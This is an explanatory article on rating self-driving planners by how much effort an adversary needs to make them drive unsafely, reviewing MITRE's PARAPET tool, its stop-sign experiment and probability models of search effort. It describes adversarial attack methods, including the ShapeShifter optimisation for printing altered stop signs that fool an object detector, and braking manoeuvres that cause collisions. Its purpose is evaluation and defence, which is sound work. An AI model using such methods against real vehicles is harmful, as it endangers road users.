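# Measuring a self-driving planner's robustness by how hard it is for an adversary to make it drive unsafely

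## What is being measured, and why measure it this way?

A self-driving system usually has one part that detects what is on the road and another, the planner, that decides how the vehicle will move, including when to brake, when to change lanes and which path to take. One way to rate a planner is to set an adversary against it and record how many trials, or how much time or money, the adversary needs to find conditions under which the vehicle drives unsafely. On this measure, a planner that fails on the third trial is less robust than one that fails on the three-thousandth. Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, proposed basing evaluations of planners on an estimate of this difficulty. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit research corporation in the United States, and built a tool called PARAPET to produce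 the estimate. Computer security researchers were already discussing the underlying idea in the early 1990s, and people who test machine-learning systems for rare failures have separately developed a very similar one.

### The parts of a test

Most of this testing takes place in simulators, because putting a real car into dangerous situations until something goes wrong is slow and risks lives. A simulator can run the same planner through thousands of staged encounters. *SafePlanner* (2026), for example, expanded 712 scenarios into 20,635 test cases for version 7.0 of Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu.

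*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the definitions that MITRE's researchers built on. A simulated drive produces a sequence of states $\mathbf{s} = [s_1, \ldots, s_t]$, which records where everything is and how it moves at each moment. A disturbance $\mathbf{x}$ is anything the adversary sets or does to influence the planner, such as an altered road sign, a false sensor reading or a manoeuvre by another car. With the planner and the rest of the environment held fixed, the disturbance determines the drive, written $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The safety property $\psi$ is a condition that must hold throughout the drive, such as the vehicle never hitting anything. A disturbance that makes the drive violate this condition, written $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$, is a counterexample, and the search for one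 is called falsification.

A single unsafe drive is enough to show that a planner violates a safety property, so it is worth searching for one. But if every collision counts as a violation, an attacker can defeat any planner in one attempt by swerving into the vehicle, and the measured effort is the same for every planner. Testers can avoid this by counting only collisions that the planner could have prevented.

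The equation $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$ also assumes that the same disturbance always produces the same result, which is not true in many simulators or on any real road. A car may miss an altered stop sign on one drive and detect the same sign on the next. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore call a disturbance a counterexample when the probability that it causes a violation exceeds a stated threshold. Under that definition, a single drive cannot establish whether a disturbance is a counterexample, even if the drive ends in a crash, because something else may have caused the crash.

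Before the search starts, the tester needs a threat model, which states what the adversary being imitated wants, knows and can do. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems along these lines and distinguishes degrees of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example by knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. If the planner has a protection, meaning an added mechanism that detects or resists disturbances, the threat model should also state whether the attacker knows about it. NIST calls an attack designed with that knowledge an adaptive attack.

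Testers also use "black box" to describe their own methods, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A black-box test treats the planner as a mapping from inputs to outputs and samples it, even when the tester has the source code. The white-box alternative is formal verification, which can prove that no counterexample exists, but Corso and colleagues note that it has trouble scaling to large systems. Falsification, which searches for a counterexample, scales better, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

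### Three quantities under one name

People who call a planner robust may be referring to any of three quantities, and a planner can do well on one and badly on another.

The most familiar is the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Let $p(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability of meeting each disturbance in everyday driving. The failure rate is then the chance that a disturbance drawn from $p$ leads to a violation:

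$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

This formula averages the planner's score over all conditions, with bad ones occurring by chance rather than being chosen by an adversary to cause a crash.

Other researchers ask how small a disturbance can be and still cause a failure. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) did this at Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They gave the planner false positions for other cars and searched for the highest perception score at which it still broke a driving rule. They had first tuned their system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors in each scenario caused no collision. The search still found failures, and most scored above the 99th percentile of what a leading object detector achieves on recorded drives. So the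 planner could crash on input that was excellent by the usual metrics. Such a search gives only an upper bound on the smallest error that causes a failure, because checking every possible error is infeasible and a smaller one may exist. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) also uses a measure of size, counting the pixels changed by an attack on a camera-guided rover.

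Search effort is a different quantity again: the number of attempts, or their cost, up to the first counterexample, where an attempt is one trial of one disturbance and usually one simulated drive. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, separated it cleanly from the failure rate. Working at DeepMind, they treated finding a failure and estimating the probability of failure as two problems with two yardsticks, and they judged an adversary by the expected number of episodes, or the expected time, until its first success. (The rover study also reports a "failure time", but that is the time within a single run until the rover leaves its permitted area. It has nothing to do with how long the search took.)

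A hypothetical planner shows how much the three can differ. Suppose it crashes only once in a million ordinary encounters with other cars, but crashes every time the car ahead brakes at a gap of 12 metres, which hardly ever happens in everyday traffic. Its failure rate may look acceptable. But an attacker who knows about the 12 metres can get in front of the vehicle, let the gap close to that distance, brake, and cause a crash on the first attempt.

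An attacker who suspects that some gap is dangerous, without knowing which, could try every half metre from 5 to 50 metres. That takes at most 91 attempts, provided the dangerous range is at least half a metre wide. Someone who drives normally and hopes for a crash will need around a million encounters. The size of the smallest disturbance that causes a crash is independent of these numbers. It might be a touch on the brakes at 12 metres or an emergency stop. Either way, an attacker who knows the dangerous gap needs one attempt, and the failure rate can be one in a million.

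Let $g(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that the planner fails when it meets disturbance $\mathbf{x}$. The failure rate is the average of $g$ over ordinary traffic. The effort of a fully informed adversary depends on the maximum of $g$ over the permitted range because, as Uesato and colleagues observe, the adversary that needs the fewest attempts on average repeats the condition where $g$ is highest. The smallest disturbance depends on how close the dangerous values of $\mathbf{x}$ are to undisturbed driving. In the example, the average is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1, and the maximum cannot be inferred from the average.

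Real planners show the same kind of gap, though it is less stark. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) saw no failures of a commercial truck planner in 2,000 random simulated episodes, while a trained search caused collisions in 94.6% of 300. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) studies attacks that a planner could have avoided, including some by braking vehicles. On CommonRoad, a benchmark platform for motion planning, one learned planner failed in 13% of the attack scenarios, compared with 3% of the unmodified ones, and another failed in 18%, compared with 4%. A failure meant an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. In one group of scenarios, where the planner had to brake once the attack became observable, every failure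 was an at-fault collision with the braking attacker. These percentages are failure rates under chosen conditions, and they leave out the work of choosing those conditions, which search effort measures.

### The case for counting effort

The oldest argument for this approach comes from computer security. Reliability engineers measure a machine by its time to failure, and Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked whether security could be measured in a similar way. They concluded that time is rarely a suitable measure for intentional failures, though it works for accidental ones. A badly secured system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it, so those years are not evidence that it is secure. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, including financial cost, elapsed time, experience and ability.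 A system's security could then be expressed as the mean effort to the next breach, or as the probability that the system resists an attack of a given effort.

Car makers' security engineers already rate attacks by how hard they are, but more coarsely. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 grades an attack's feasibility on a four-level scale, from "high" for attacks that take little effort to "very low" for those that take very high effort. One permitted way to choose the grade is to consider how long the attack takes and what the attacker knows about the component. A count of simulated attempts would be a finer measure, because two planners with the same grade could differ by a factor of a hundred in the number of attempts needed.

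The first reason to measure planners this way is that an adversary picks conditions on purpose. Rarity protects a vehicle only against chance, not against someone who knows the rare condition and can reproduce it. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude that an effective disturbance is no longer a rare corner case once it has been discovered. The one-in-a-million figure for the 12-metre gap holds only while nobody exploits the gap.

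An adversary can do far more things than any fixed set of tests could cover. Suppose an attacker controls only one car's acceleration, choosing one of ten settings each second for twenty seconds. That already gives $10^{20}$ possible manoeuvres, even without altering a sign or a sensor reading. Fixed sets are still the normal way to compare planners. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), for instance, reports scores on standard splits of the nuPlan driving benchmark, then reruns one of those splits with up to two adversarial road users at a time in place of normal traffic.

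A list of known failures can miss important ones. Uesato and colleagues found some evidence of this when they reran trained agents from the starting conditions that had led to failures during training. One of their five simulated humanoids, which had to stay upright, never fell in these reruns, although it still fell in random testing. In their driving task, fewer than 20 of the training conditions were usable and none produced a failure, but the cars still hit walls on other tracks. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and keep its other weaknesses. The same would presumably happen to a planner whose developers kept fixing whatever failures a public test set exposed.

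The problem gets worse when the tests are supposed to rank protections. Suppose protection A catches 990 of 1,000 altered stop signs and protection B catches 950. A looks better, but if it works by recognising the style of those particular signs, an attacker may need ten tries to design a new one that gets past it and several hundred to get past B. Molina-Markham and colleagues raise this reversal as a possibility but did not demonstrate it. Their experiment showed only that two protections could be indistinguishable on a badly chosen subset of disturbances. The worry is still reasonable given how developers build such protections. According to NIST, protections for machine-learning systems mostly lack the kind of proof that cryptography can offer, people adopt them because they appear to work, and new attacks may defeat them.

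Giving up the fixed set means losing the direct comparison of scores that is possible when every planner faces the same tests. An effort measurement gives each planner its own tests, chosen to defeat it, so the procedure for choosing them has to stay constant.

### Whose effort is it?

The first serious objection is that effort depends on the attacker as much as on the planner. In the braking example, the effort was 1, 91 or about a million attempts for the same planner, depending only on the attacker's knowledge and method. Littlewood and colleagues also count studying a system off-line, or practising on a different one, as part of the effort. An attacker who tries 91 gaps on a borrowed copy and then brakes once on the road has made either 1 attempt or 92, depending on whether the practice counts.

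The usual reply is to accept the point and report the number with its conditions. Littlewood and colleagues preferred to treat security as the ability to resist attacks under a specified pattern of effort, rather than average over everything attackers might do. Molina-Markham and colleagues attach the same condition to PARAPET's estimate, which applies "if the adversary used a similar strategy". The conditions have to include the search strategy as well as the threat model, because two searchers with identical access can differ enormously in skill.

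The rival measures are conditional too, which supports the reply. A failure rate holds for a particular mix of traffic and would change in another city. The size of the smallest disturbance depends on how disturbances are measured. Sadeghi and colleagues used two perception scores, one of which penalises losing sight of a car for a long unbroken stretch, and the searches found different errors depending on which score they maximised.

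This reply only partly answers the objection. Engineers can check their model of traffic against recordings, but they have much less evidence about attackers, who are few, do not publish their methods, and can switch to a better one after reading the evaluation. A buyer or regulator can therefore learn about real attacks from the measured effort only to the extent that real attackers resemble the simulated one. A cleverer attacker with the same access may need far fewer attempts.

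Stating the conditions makes the number checkable, since a count of forty attempts means nothing without them. Suppose an attacker controls one car's speed, cannot see the planner's code, and chooses each manoeuvre by a published algorithm. If this attacker needs forty simulated drives to cause the first avoidable collision, someone else can repeat the test and try to cause one in fewer drives with a different algorithm.

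## How did the original proposal work, and what did it find?

To use PARAPET, a tester first writes computer programs that define what the adversary can do, how the protection responds and what counts as safe driving. The tool then simulates drives, scores how well each disturbance worked, and uses the scores to choose the next one. Molina-Markham and colleagues tried it on a single case, in which a car has to recognise a stop sign that an attacker has altered. In about ten days of computing, the tool found no altered stop sign that made the car drive unsafely. The researchers did not estimate how many attempts an adversary would need, although that was the purpose of the proposal.

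### Writing the assumptions as programs

The approach came out of satellite navigation. *Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Trust Inference Engine*, a 2020 Inside GNSS article by Andres Molina-Markham and Joseph Rushanan, described software that judges how far to trust a position fix. In one example, the software compares the fix with a map. If the reported elevation does not match the ground at that spot, trust drops to around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It drops below 0.2 only if the fix is also away from any road. Later that year, according to MITRE's *Evaluating Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, Molina-Markham told a robotics security conference that his group wanted to apply such methods to automated driving. They hoped to assess vehicles during development and to warn of attacks during driving.

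For PARAPET, the group combined its assumptions in what it calls a probabilistic trust model, which typically has four parts:

- The adversarial model states which disturbances the adversary can create, how likely each one is beforehand, how it probably affects the sensor readings, and what the adversary knows.
- The protection model describes how the protection reacts to those readings or changes them.
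- The trust inference model estimates how likely the planner is to drive safely, using readings that the adversary may have corrupted.
- The assurance metrics turn these probabilities into a score for each disturbance and an estimate of how hard it is to find an effective one.

Testers write these models as generative programs, which make random choices as they run. A program for the stop-sign case might choose whether an adversary is present, then the angle of the sign, then each detector's output. A trace, $\omega$, is the record of the choices in one run. A program $P$ with parameters $\mathbf{z}$ produces each trace with probability $p(\omega; P, \mathbf{z})$. The tester can use these traces to set up simulated drives.

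Languages for such programs, including Gen, can also work backwards from sensor readings $\mathbf{y}$ to estimate $p(\omega \mid \mathbf{y}; P, \mathbf{z})$, the probability of each trace given those readings. If an adversary is present in most of the probable traces, an attack is probably under way.

### Two thresholds instead of a yes or no

Most falsification tools look for a disturbance that minimises some cost, such as the closest distance between two cars. Corso and colleagues define the cost so that it falls below a threshold $\epsilon$ exactly when the disturbance is a counterexample. PARAPET adds a second threshold, $\delta$, which sets how high the probability of failure $g(\mathbf{x})$ must be for a disturbance to count as a counterexample. The score of a disturbance, $J(\mathbf{x})$, should then satisfy

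$$J(\mathbf{x}) < \epsilon \iff g(\mathbf{x}) > \delta$$

Suppose the tester sets $\delta$ to 0.8. A sign then counts as a counterexample if it makes the car drive through the junction in an estimated 85% of drives, but not if it does so in only 60%. With a lower $\delta$, more signs qualify and the adversary can expect to find one sooner. The search effort therefore means little unless the tester also reports $\delta$. Molina-Markham and colleagues give no value for either threshold in their experiment.

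PARAPET estimates $g(\mathbf{x})$ from the sensor readings, without counting failures. If the detector recognises a sign only in the last few metres, the model can assign a high probability of failure even though the car stopped on that drive. This saves a lot of simulation, because measuring a failure rate of 85% directly would take dozens of drives past the same sign. But whether a sign counts as a counterexample depends on the tester's model as well as the planner.

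### How the search picks the next disturbance

Each simulated drive took about an hour, which ruled out trying thousands of signs. Molina-Markham and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimisation, which uses some computation to choose each trial carefully so that fewer trials are needed. Frazier (2018) recommends it in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* for problems with fewer than about 20 inputs, where each evaluation takes minutes or hours and only a few hundred are feasible. The stop-sign case fits that description well, with five inputs and 250 drives.

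The search first runs a set of trials spread over the space of possible disturbances and fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to their scores. For each untried disturbance $\mathbf{x}$, the model gives a predicted score $\mu(\mathbf{x})$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\mathbf{x})$. The model assumes that similar disturbances get similar scores. After a drive past a sign tilted by 10 degrees, the uncertainty is fairly low at 11 degrees but has barely changed at 40. The search then picks the most promising disturbance, simulates a drive with it, updates the model and repeats these steps until the budget runs out.

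"Most promising" needs a definition, and PARAPET uses a common one called expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the next score would beat the lowest score so far, $J_{\min}$, counting a score that does not beat it as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(\mathbf{x}) = \left(J_{\min} - \mu(\mathbf{x})\right)\Phi(z) + \sigma(\mathbf{x})\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{J_{\min} - \mu(\mathbf{x})}{\sigma(\mathbf{x})}$$

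Here $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. *Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization Via Subspace Acquisition Functions* (2024) explains that the value is high where the predicted score is low and the uncertainty is large. *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) describes this as a balance between exploitation (sampling near the best result so far) and exploration (sampling where little is known).

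Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.68. The model predicts 0.70 for one sign, with an uncertainty of 0.01, and 0.80 for another, with an uncertainty of 0.20. The expected improvement is about 0.0001 for the first sign and 0.034 for the second. The search tries the second sign, although its predicted score is higher, because it has a realistic chance of scoring well below 0.68.

Standard expected improvement is zero for any disturbance the search has already tried. That makes sense when repeating a test would give the same score, but outcomes here are partly random, so a dangerous sign could look harmless on its only drive. Frazier gives a version for noisy results, but Molina-Markham and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

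### The stop-sign case

The adversary in the experiment wants the car to miss a stop sign until it is too late to brake. The adversary cannot get into the car's computers or alter its digital images, but can print a sign and choose how to mount it. The adversary also knows the structure and weights of Faster R-CNN, one of the car's two object detectors, because anyone can download that model.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, had developed the method for designing the sign. It alters the colours of the red area so that Faster R-CNN reports something else, such as a person or a sports ball. In simplified form, it looks for the altered sign $q$ that minimises

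$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[L(M_t(q), y')\right] + c\,\lVert q - q_0 \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how far the detector is from reporting the attacker's chosen object $y'$, averaged over many scenes $M_t$ that show the sign at random positions, sizes and rotations. The second term, weighted by the constant $c$, penalises any departure from the ordinary sign $q_0$. A smaller $c$ gives a sign that looks stranger but whose effect on the detector better survives printing, distance and changing light. Chen and colleagues drove slowly across a car park towards a strongly altered stop sign designed to be detected as a person. Faster R-CNN recognised the altered sign as a stop sign in one of 405 video frames, and recognised an ordinary stop sign next to it in all of them.

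PARAPET's search could vary $c$, the sign's mounting height, and its rotation around three axes (roll, pitch and yaw). The protection was meant to notice that something was wrong and hand control back to the driver. It combined Faster R-CNN with a second detector, YOLOv3, and with GPS and a map of where stop signs should be. Molina-Markham and colleagues ran 45 simulated drives without an adversary, in varied weather and road conditions, to learn how closely the two detectors normally agree. They assumed that every degree of correlation between the detectors is equally likely during an attack.

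This example uses invented numbers to show how an alert arises. The detectors' agreement is scored from 0 to 1, and the score falls below 0.1 in 1 out of 1,000 normal readings. During an attack, all scores are assumed to be equally likely, so 100 out of 1,000 readings fall below 0.1. If 1% of signs are altered, one reading below 0.1 raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 50%, and a second independent one raises it to 99%.

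Under the same assumption, strong agreement lowers the estimated probability of an attack. If agreement exceeds 0.9 in 80% of normal readings, a single reading above 0.9 cuts that probability from 1% to about 0.13%. A sign that fools both detectors at once would therefore lower the estimate from this part of the protection, and only the map and GPS could show that a sign was missing.

Whether an attacker could make such a sign depends on how well an attack on one detector works on another. Chen and colleagues tested their signs on seven other detectors. One sign was designed to pass for anything except a stop sign, but six of the seven recognised it as a stop sign in all 15 photographs, so comparing Faster R-CNN with any of those six would probably have exposed the attack. The person sign worked better on other detectors. One detector recognised it as a stop sign in only one photograph, and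 another in only two. YOLOv3 was not among the seven. Since it is also public, an attacker could try to design a sign against both of the car's detectors, and such a sign would test this protection harder than signs designed against Faster R-CNN alone.

The uniform distribution expresses ignorance about attacks and does not come from attack data. *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) instead calibrates its trust in reported positions on real GPS spoofing data. As a reported position becomes less plausible, the expected trust shifts from the level typical of honest robots towards the level typical of the stealthiest spoofing. Such data covers only recorded attacks, however, and part of the model will always be a matter of judgement. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) notes that there is no "trust sensor", so designers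 have to define their own functions for turning sensor data into measurements of trust.

### What the score rewards

Molina-Markham and colleagues gave disturbances partial credit, because a score that recorded only success or failure could not guide the search until it had already succeeded. A disturbance is fully effective if the car fails to detect the sign and the protection raises no alert. It is moderately effective if the alert comes too late to stop, or late enough that stopping requires unsafe braking. At 50 km/h, ignoring the driver's reaction time, a car needs about 12 metres to stop with hard braking and 32 metres with gentle braking. An alert 10 metres before the line would therefore be too late, and one at 20 metres would force the driver to brake hard.

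The score gives a disturbance a little credit for causing a needless alert, one raised when the planner would probably have seen the sign and stopped anyway. Needless alerts count because a protection that raised the alarm at every stop sign would never miss an attack but would be useless. The score also favours signs that people are less likely to notice, because someone would remove a conspicuous one.

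Combining all this in one number conflicts with the definition of the thresholds. Two signs can cause failures equally often and still get different scores because one looks stranger. A single cut-off $\epsilon$ then cannot separate the signs with $g(\mathbf{x}) > \delta$ from the rest, unless the adjustment for strangeness is too small to move any sign across the cut-off. Molina-Markham and colleagues describe the score in words and give no formula, so readers cannot check whether the adjustment is that small.

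The direction of the score is also unclear. Dangerous disturbances are defined to have low scores, so a penalty for conspicuous signs should raise their scores. Yet Molina-Markham and colleagues attribute a slight downward trend in the scores of larger disturbances to this penalty.

### Ten days without a counterexample

The simulations ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with one camera on the front of the car. The search started with 100 drives, then used Bayesian optimisation to choose 150 more. At about an hour each, the 250 drives come to a little over ten days. None of the 150 drives chosen by Bayesian optimisation produced unsafe behaviour.

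Molina-Markham and colleagues say that this offers insight into how hard the protection is to defeat. It offers some, but they report no control experiment, such as a separate search against a trivial protection that never raises an alert. They did compare the two protections on a common set of disturbances, which is the kind of test they argue against, and the scores differed wherever the real protection raised an alert. If a search against the trivial protection had found an effective sign after ten drives, the 150 unsuccessful drives against the real one would be good evidence for the real protection. If that search had also found nothing, the more likely explanation would be that the signs were too weak to fool the car in the first place.

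Molina-Markham and colleagues may have used weak signs. The three disturbances whose details they published have values of $c$ between 0.005 and 0.010. Chen and colleagues used 0.002 for the strong versions of two of their signs and 0.005 for the strong person sign. With $c$ at 0.010, their person sign stopped Faster R-CNN from recognising a stop sign in only 2 of 15 photographs, compared with 14 of 15 for the strong version. Molina-Markham and colleagues don't give the range of $c$ in their search or the object that their signs imitated, so we can't be sure that their signs were weak.

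The scores from the search also resembled those from the earlier comparison. A guided search should find lower scores as it learns where the weak points are. If the scores stayed about the same, either the starting drives were already close to the lowest score this adversary could reach, or the Gaussian process had not learned enough to find lower ones.

The simulated adversary had one advantage over a real one, because after every drive its search received a score that depended on how the protection had reacted and how late any alert came. An attacker standing at the junction would see whether the car stopped but might not know whether an alert had sounded inside.

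### Three signs in a car park

To check the simulator, Molina-Markham and colleagues printed three of the signs at full size and tested them with a real vehicle in an urban car park around noon on a partly cloudy day. They chose the signs with the lowest and highest simulated scores and one with an average score, and set up the simulations to match the vehicle's movements at the site.

| Simulated score | Real score | Strength $c$ | Height (feet from normal) | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
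|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.0077 | 0.36 | 5° | 22° | −23° |
| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.0100 | −0.48 | −12° | −3° | −23° |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0050 | −0.05 | 22° | −22° | 5° |

The real scores put the signs in the same order as the simulated ones. Molina-Markham and colleagues conclude from this that disturbances that work in simulation are likely to work in practice. Three signs are very few to support that conclusion, because two random rankings of three items agree one time in six, and the two lower simulated scores differ by only 0.02. Those two signs also scored higher on the real vehicle, by 0.14 and 0.17, so a threshold chosen in simulation might classify them differently on the road. For example, a threshold of 0.75 would make both signs counterexamples in the simulator but neither in the car park.

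The test also provides little evidence about dangerous signs, because Molina-Markham and colleagues do not report that any of the three made the vehicle behave unsafely. It shows that the simulator can roughly rank signs the protection can handle. They would need to find a counterexample before they could check whether it carries over to the road.

Real trials like these are slow, which helps explain why there were only three. Chen and colleagues needed more than 30 minutes to print some of their signs. In *Talk Proposal* (2019), the ShapeShifter team recalled that this work took repeated rounds of designing, printing and testing, and gave this as a reason for looking for an easier way to evaluate attacks.

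### The missing estimate

PARAPET is supposed to return any counterexamples it finds. If it finds none, it is supposed to return every disturbance it tried, with the sensor readings, and an estimate of how many attempts an adversary with a similar strategy would need. Molina-Markham and colleagues report only the number of iterations and the computing time. Their experiment is a censored search, meaning that it used up its budget without finding a failure, so it gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. That limit is 150 attempts, or 250 if the starting drives count and also contained no counterexample. If the 150 signs had been independent random draws, they would also have put an upper limit on the failure probability, but the search chose each sign based on earlier results.

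The group planned to turn the lower limit into an estimate using coverage metrics, which measure how thorough a search has been. Corso and colleagues describe three kinds. Probabilistic coverage is the statistical confidence that the failure rate lies below a chosen limit. Disturbance-space coverage measures how well the disturbances tried so far fill the space of possible disturbances, for instance by the radius of the largest gap between them. State-space coverage measures how well the simulated drives fill the space of situations on the road. State-space coverage can stay low however long the search runs, because disturbances may be unable to produce many of those situations.

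Five parameters are already a lot to cover with 250 drives. Trying every combination of just three values per parameter takes $3^5 = 243$ drives, nearly the whole experiment. Ten values each would take 100,000 drives, or more than eleven years on one machine at an hour per drive. A guided search can skip regions where its model predicts no danger, but those predictions rely on similar signs getting similar scores, so the search could easily miss a sign that works only within a narrow range of angles.

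Molina-Markham and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were exploring coverage metrics for this purpose. They do not appear to have published any such metrics since, or an estimate of the number of attempts for the stop-sign case.

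## What must be assumed before attempts become a probability?

A count of attempts describes only the search that produced it. MITRE's 150 unsuccessful drives are not enough on their own to work out how likely another adversary would be to succeed in 150 more. Calculating that probability requires a model of how attempts lead to unsafe driving, and any such model must make assumptions about the planner, the simulator and the adversary.

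### Random search

Random search is the easiest case to model, because the adversary draws every disturbance independently from the same distribution. As before, $g(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the planner fails when it meets disturbance $\mathbf{x}$. Let $p$ be the average of $g(\mathbf{x})$ over the distribution that the adversary draws from, and let $T$ be the attempt on which the planner first fails. Each attempt ends safely with probability $1-p$, so the probability that the first $n$ attempts all end safely is

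$$P(T > n) = (1-p)^n$$

The mean follows from this. The adversary always makes the first attempt, and makes attempt $n+1$ only if the first $n$ ended safely. Adding up the probabilities of making each attempt gives the average number of attempts:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} (1-p)^n = \frac{1}{p}$$

If $p$ is 0.001, a search takes 1,000 attempts on average. The median is 693, because a few very long searches pull the mean up, and 63% of searches succeed within 1,000 attempts. About one search in twenty succeeds within 52 attempts, while an adversary who wants a 95% chance of success must allow for 2,995. Two searches against the same planner could therefore easily differ in length by a factor of ten or more through luck alone.

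Some planners fail much less often. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports a failure rate of 0.0000846 for its planner, or 11 failures in 130,000 simulations. If those simulations were independent random draws, an adversary would need about 11,800 attempts on average to cause a failure, and about 35,400 for a 95% chance of causing one. At an hour per drive, as in MITRE's experiment, 35,400 attempts would take four years on one machine.

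Uesato and colleagues used the same formula to show how little ordinary testing can reveal. Their median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, so it would take about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. That is more episodes than the agent was trained on. Elsewhere, they mistakenly write that the chance of having seen no failure after $2/p$ attempts is still above 50%, when their own formula gives about 14%.

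The model is memoryless. If $p = 0.001$, then after 1,000 safe attempts the expected number of further attempts needed to cause unsafe driving is still 1,000, because the formula treats $p$ as known. A tester who didn't know $p$ would probably lower their estimate of it after watching 1,000 safe drives.

### The best-informed adversary

Now suppose that the adversary knows $g(\mathbf{x})$ for every permitted disturbance. Uesato and colleagues leave it to the reader to prove that repeating the disturbance with the highest $g$ is then the best strategy. The proof is short. Let $M$ be the highest value of $g$. Whatever the adversary has tried so far, the next attempt causes a failure with probability at most $M$, so it ends safely with probability at least $1-M$. For any strategy, then,

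$$P(T > n) \geq (1-M)^n$$

Summing this over all $n$, as before, gives $\mathbb{E}[T] \geq 1/M$. An adversary who keeps repeating the best disturbance has $P(T > n) = (1-M)^n$ and a mean of $1/M$, so no strategy has a lower mean. Because the bound on $P(T > n)$ holds for every $n$, repetition also gives the lowest median and the highest chance of success within any number of attempts.

The mean effort of random search can then be split into two factors:

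$$\frac{1}{p} = \frac{1}{M} \times \frac{M}{p}$$

Suppose the most effective altered stop sign works on 40% of drives and a randomly chosen sign works on 0.01%. An adversary who picks signs at random needs 10,000 attempts on average. An adversary who knows the best sign still needs 2.5 on average, because that sign doesn't work on every drive. The random searcher needs 4,000 times as many attempts because it doesn't know which sign to use.

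In a deterministic simulator, the same disturbance always gives the same result, so $g(\mathbf{x})$ is either 0 or 1. If any failure exists, $M$ is 1 and the best-informed adversary needs one attempt. An adversary needs more only if it doesn't know which disturbances cause a failure. Against the best-informed adversary, a planner that crashes at one particular braking gap therefore gets the same score as one that crashes at every gap. To tell them apart, the tester has to limit what the adversary knows, and the measured effort then depends on that limit.

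### How deterministic are the simulators?

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, calls determinism a key assumption of testing in simulation. But *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already found significant variation between repeated runs in CARLA, the simulator that MITRE's researchers used, even when the initial conditions and the sequence of events were identical.

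Software testers call a test flaky if repeating it can change the result. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz's group found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and the rendering engine. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) covered five test set-ups in two open-source simulators. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) cites that study's finding that the share of flaky tests in the worst set-ups reached 68% under one definition of flakiness and 74% under another. Repeating tests also changed how many failures the searches found.

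In a flaky simulator, $g$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the disturbance that first causes a crash need not be the one with the highest $g$. The adversary may be able to raise $g$ by modifying that disturbance. Valle and colleagues studied an elevator dispatching system and a small mobile robot, both of which gave varying results on the same test. They cut failure-causing tests down to the parts needed to reproduce the failure, and the shortened tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals. If driving tests behave similarly, an adversary who finds a long manoeuvre that works one time in ten might raise its success rate by removing the irrelevant parts.

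### What the formulas take for granted

The formula for random search holds if the adversary draws from a known distribution, keeps the same strategy, and can see when an attempt has succeeded, and if the runs are independent, the planner does not change, and the noise model is right. Real tests and attackers can violate any of these assumptions, and some violations matter much more than others.

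To turn attempts into a probability, we must assume a distribution over disturbances, because the value of $p$ depends on the distribution as much as on the planner. In the earlier braking example, $p$ is 1/91 if the adversary picks at random from the 91 gaps, and one in a million if the adversary relies on normal traffic.

Warner and colleagues needed a distribution for the errors in their truck's estimates of a nearby vehicle's position. Measuring real sensor noise is expensive and the results apply to only one set of hardware, so they used the largest errors that a safety requirement would allow. At a distance of 50 metres along the road, for example, the error has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is plausible, but it assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than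 larger ones. A planner might reject a sudden 5-metre jump in another car's position as a glitch but accept a 1-metre jump that leads to a crash.

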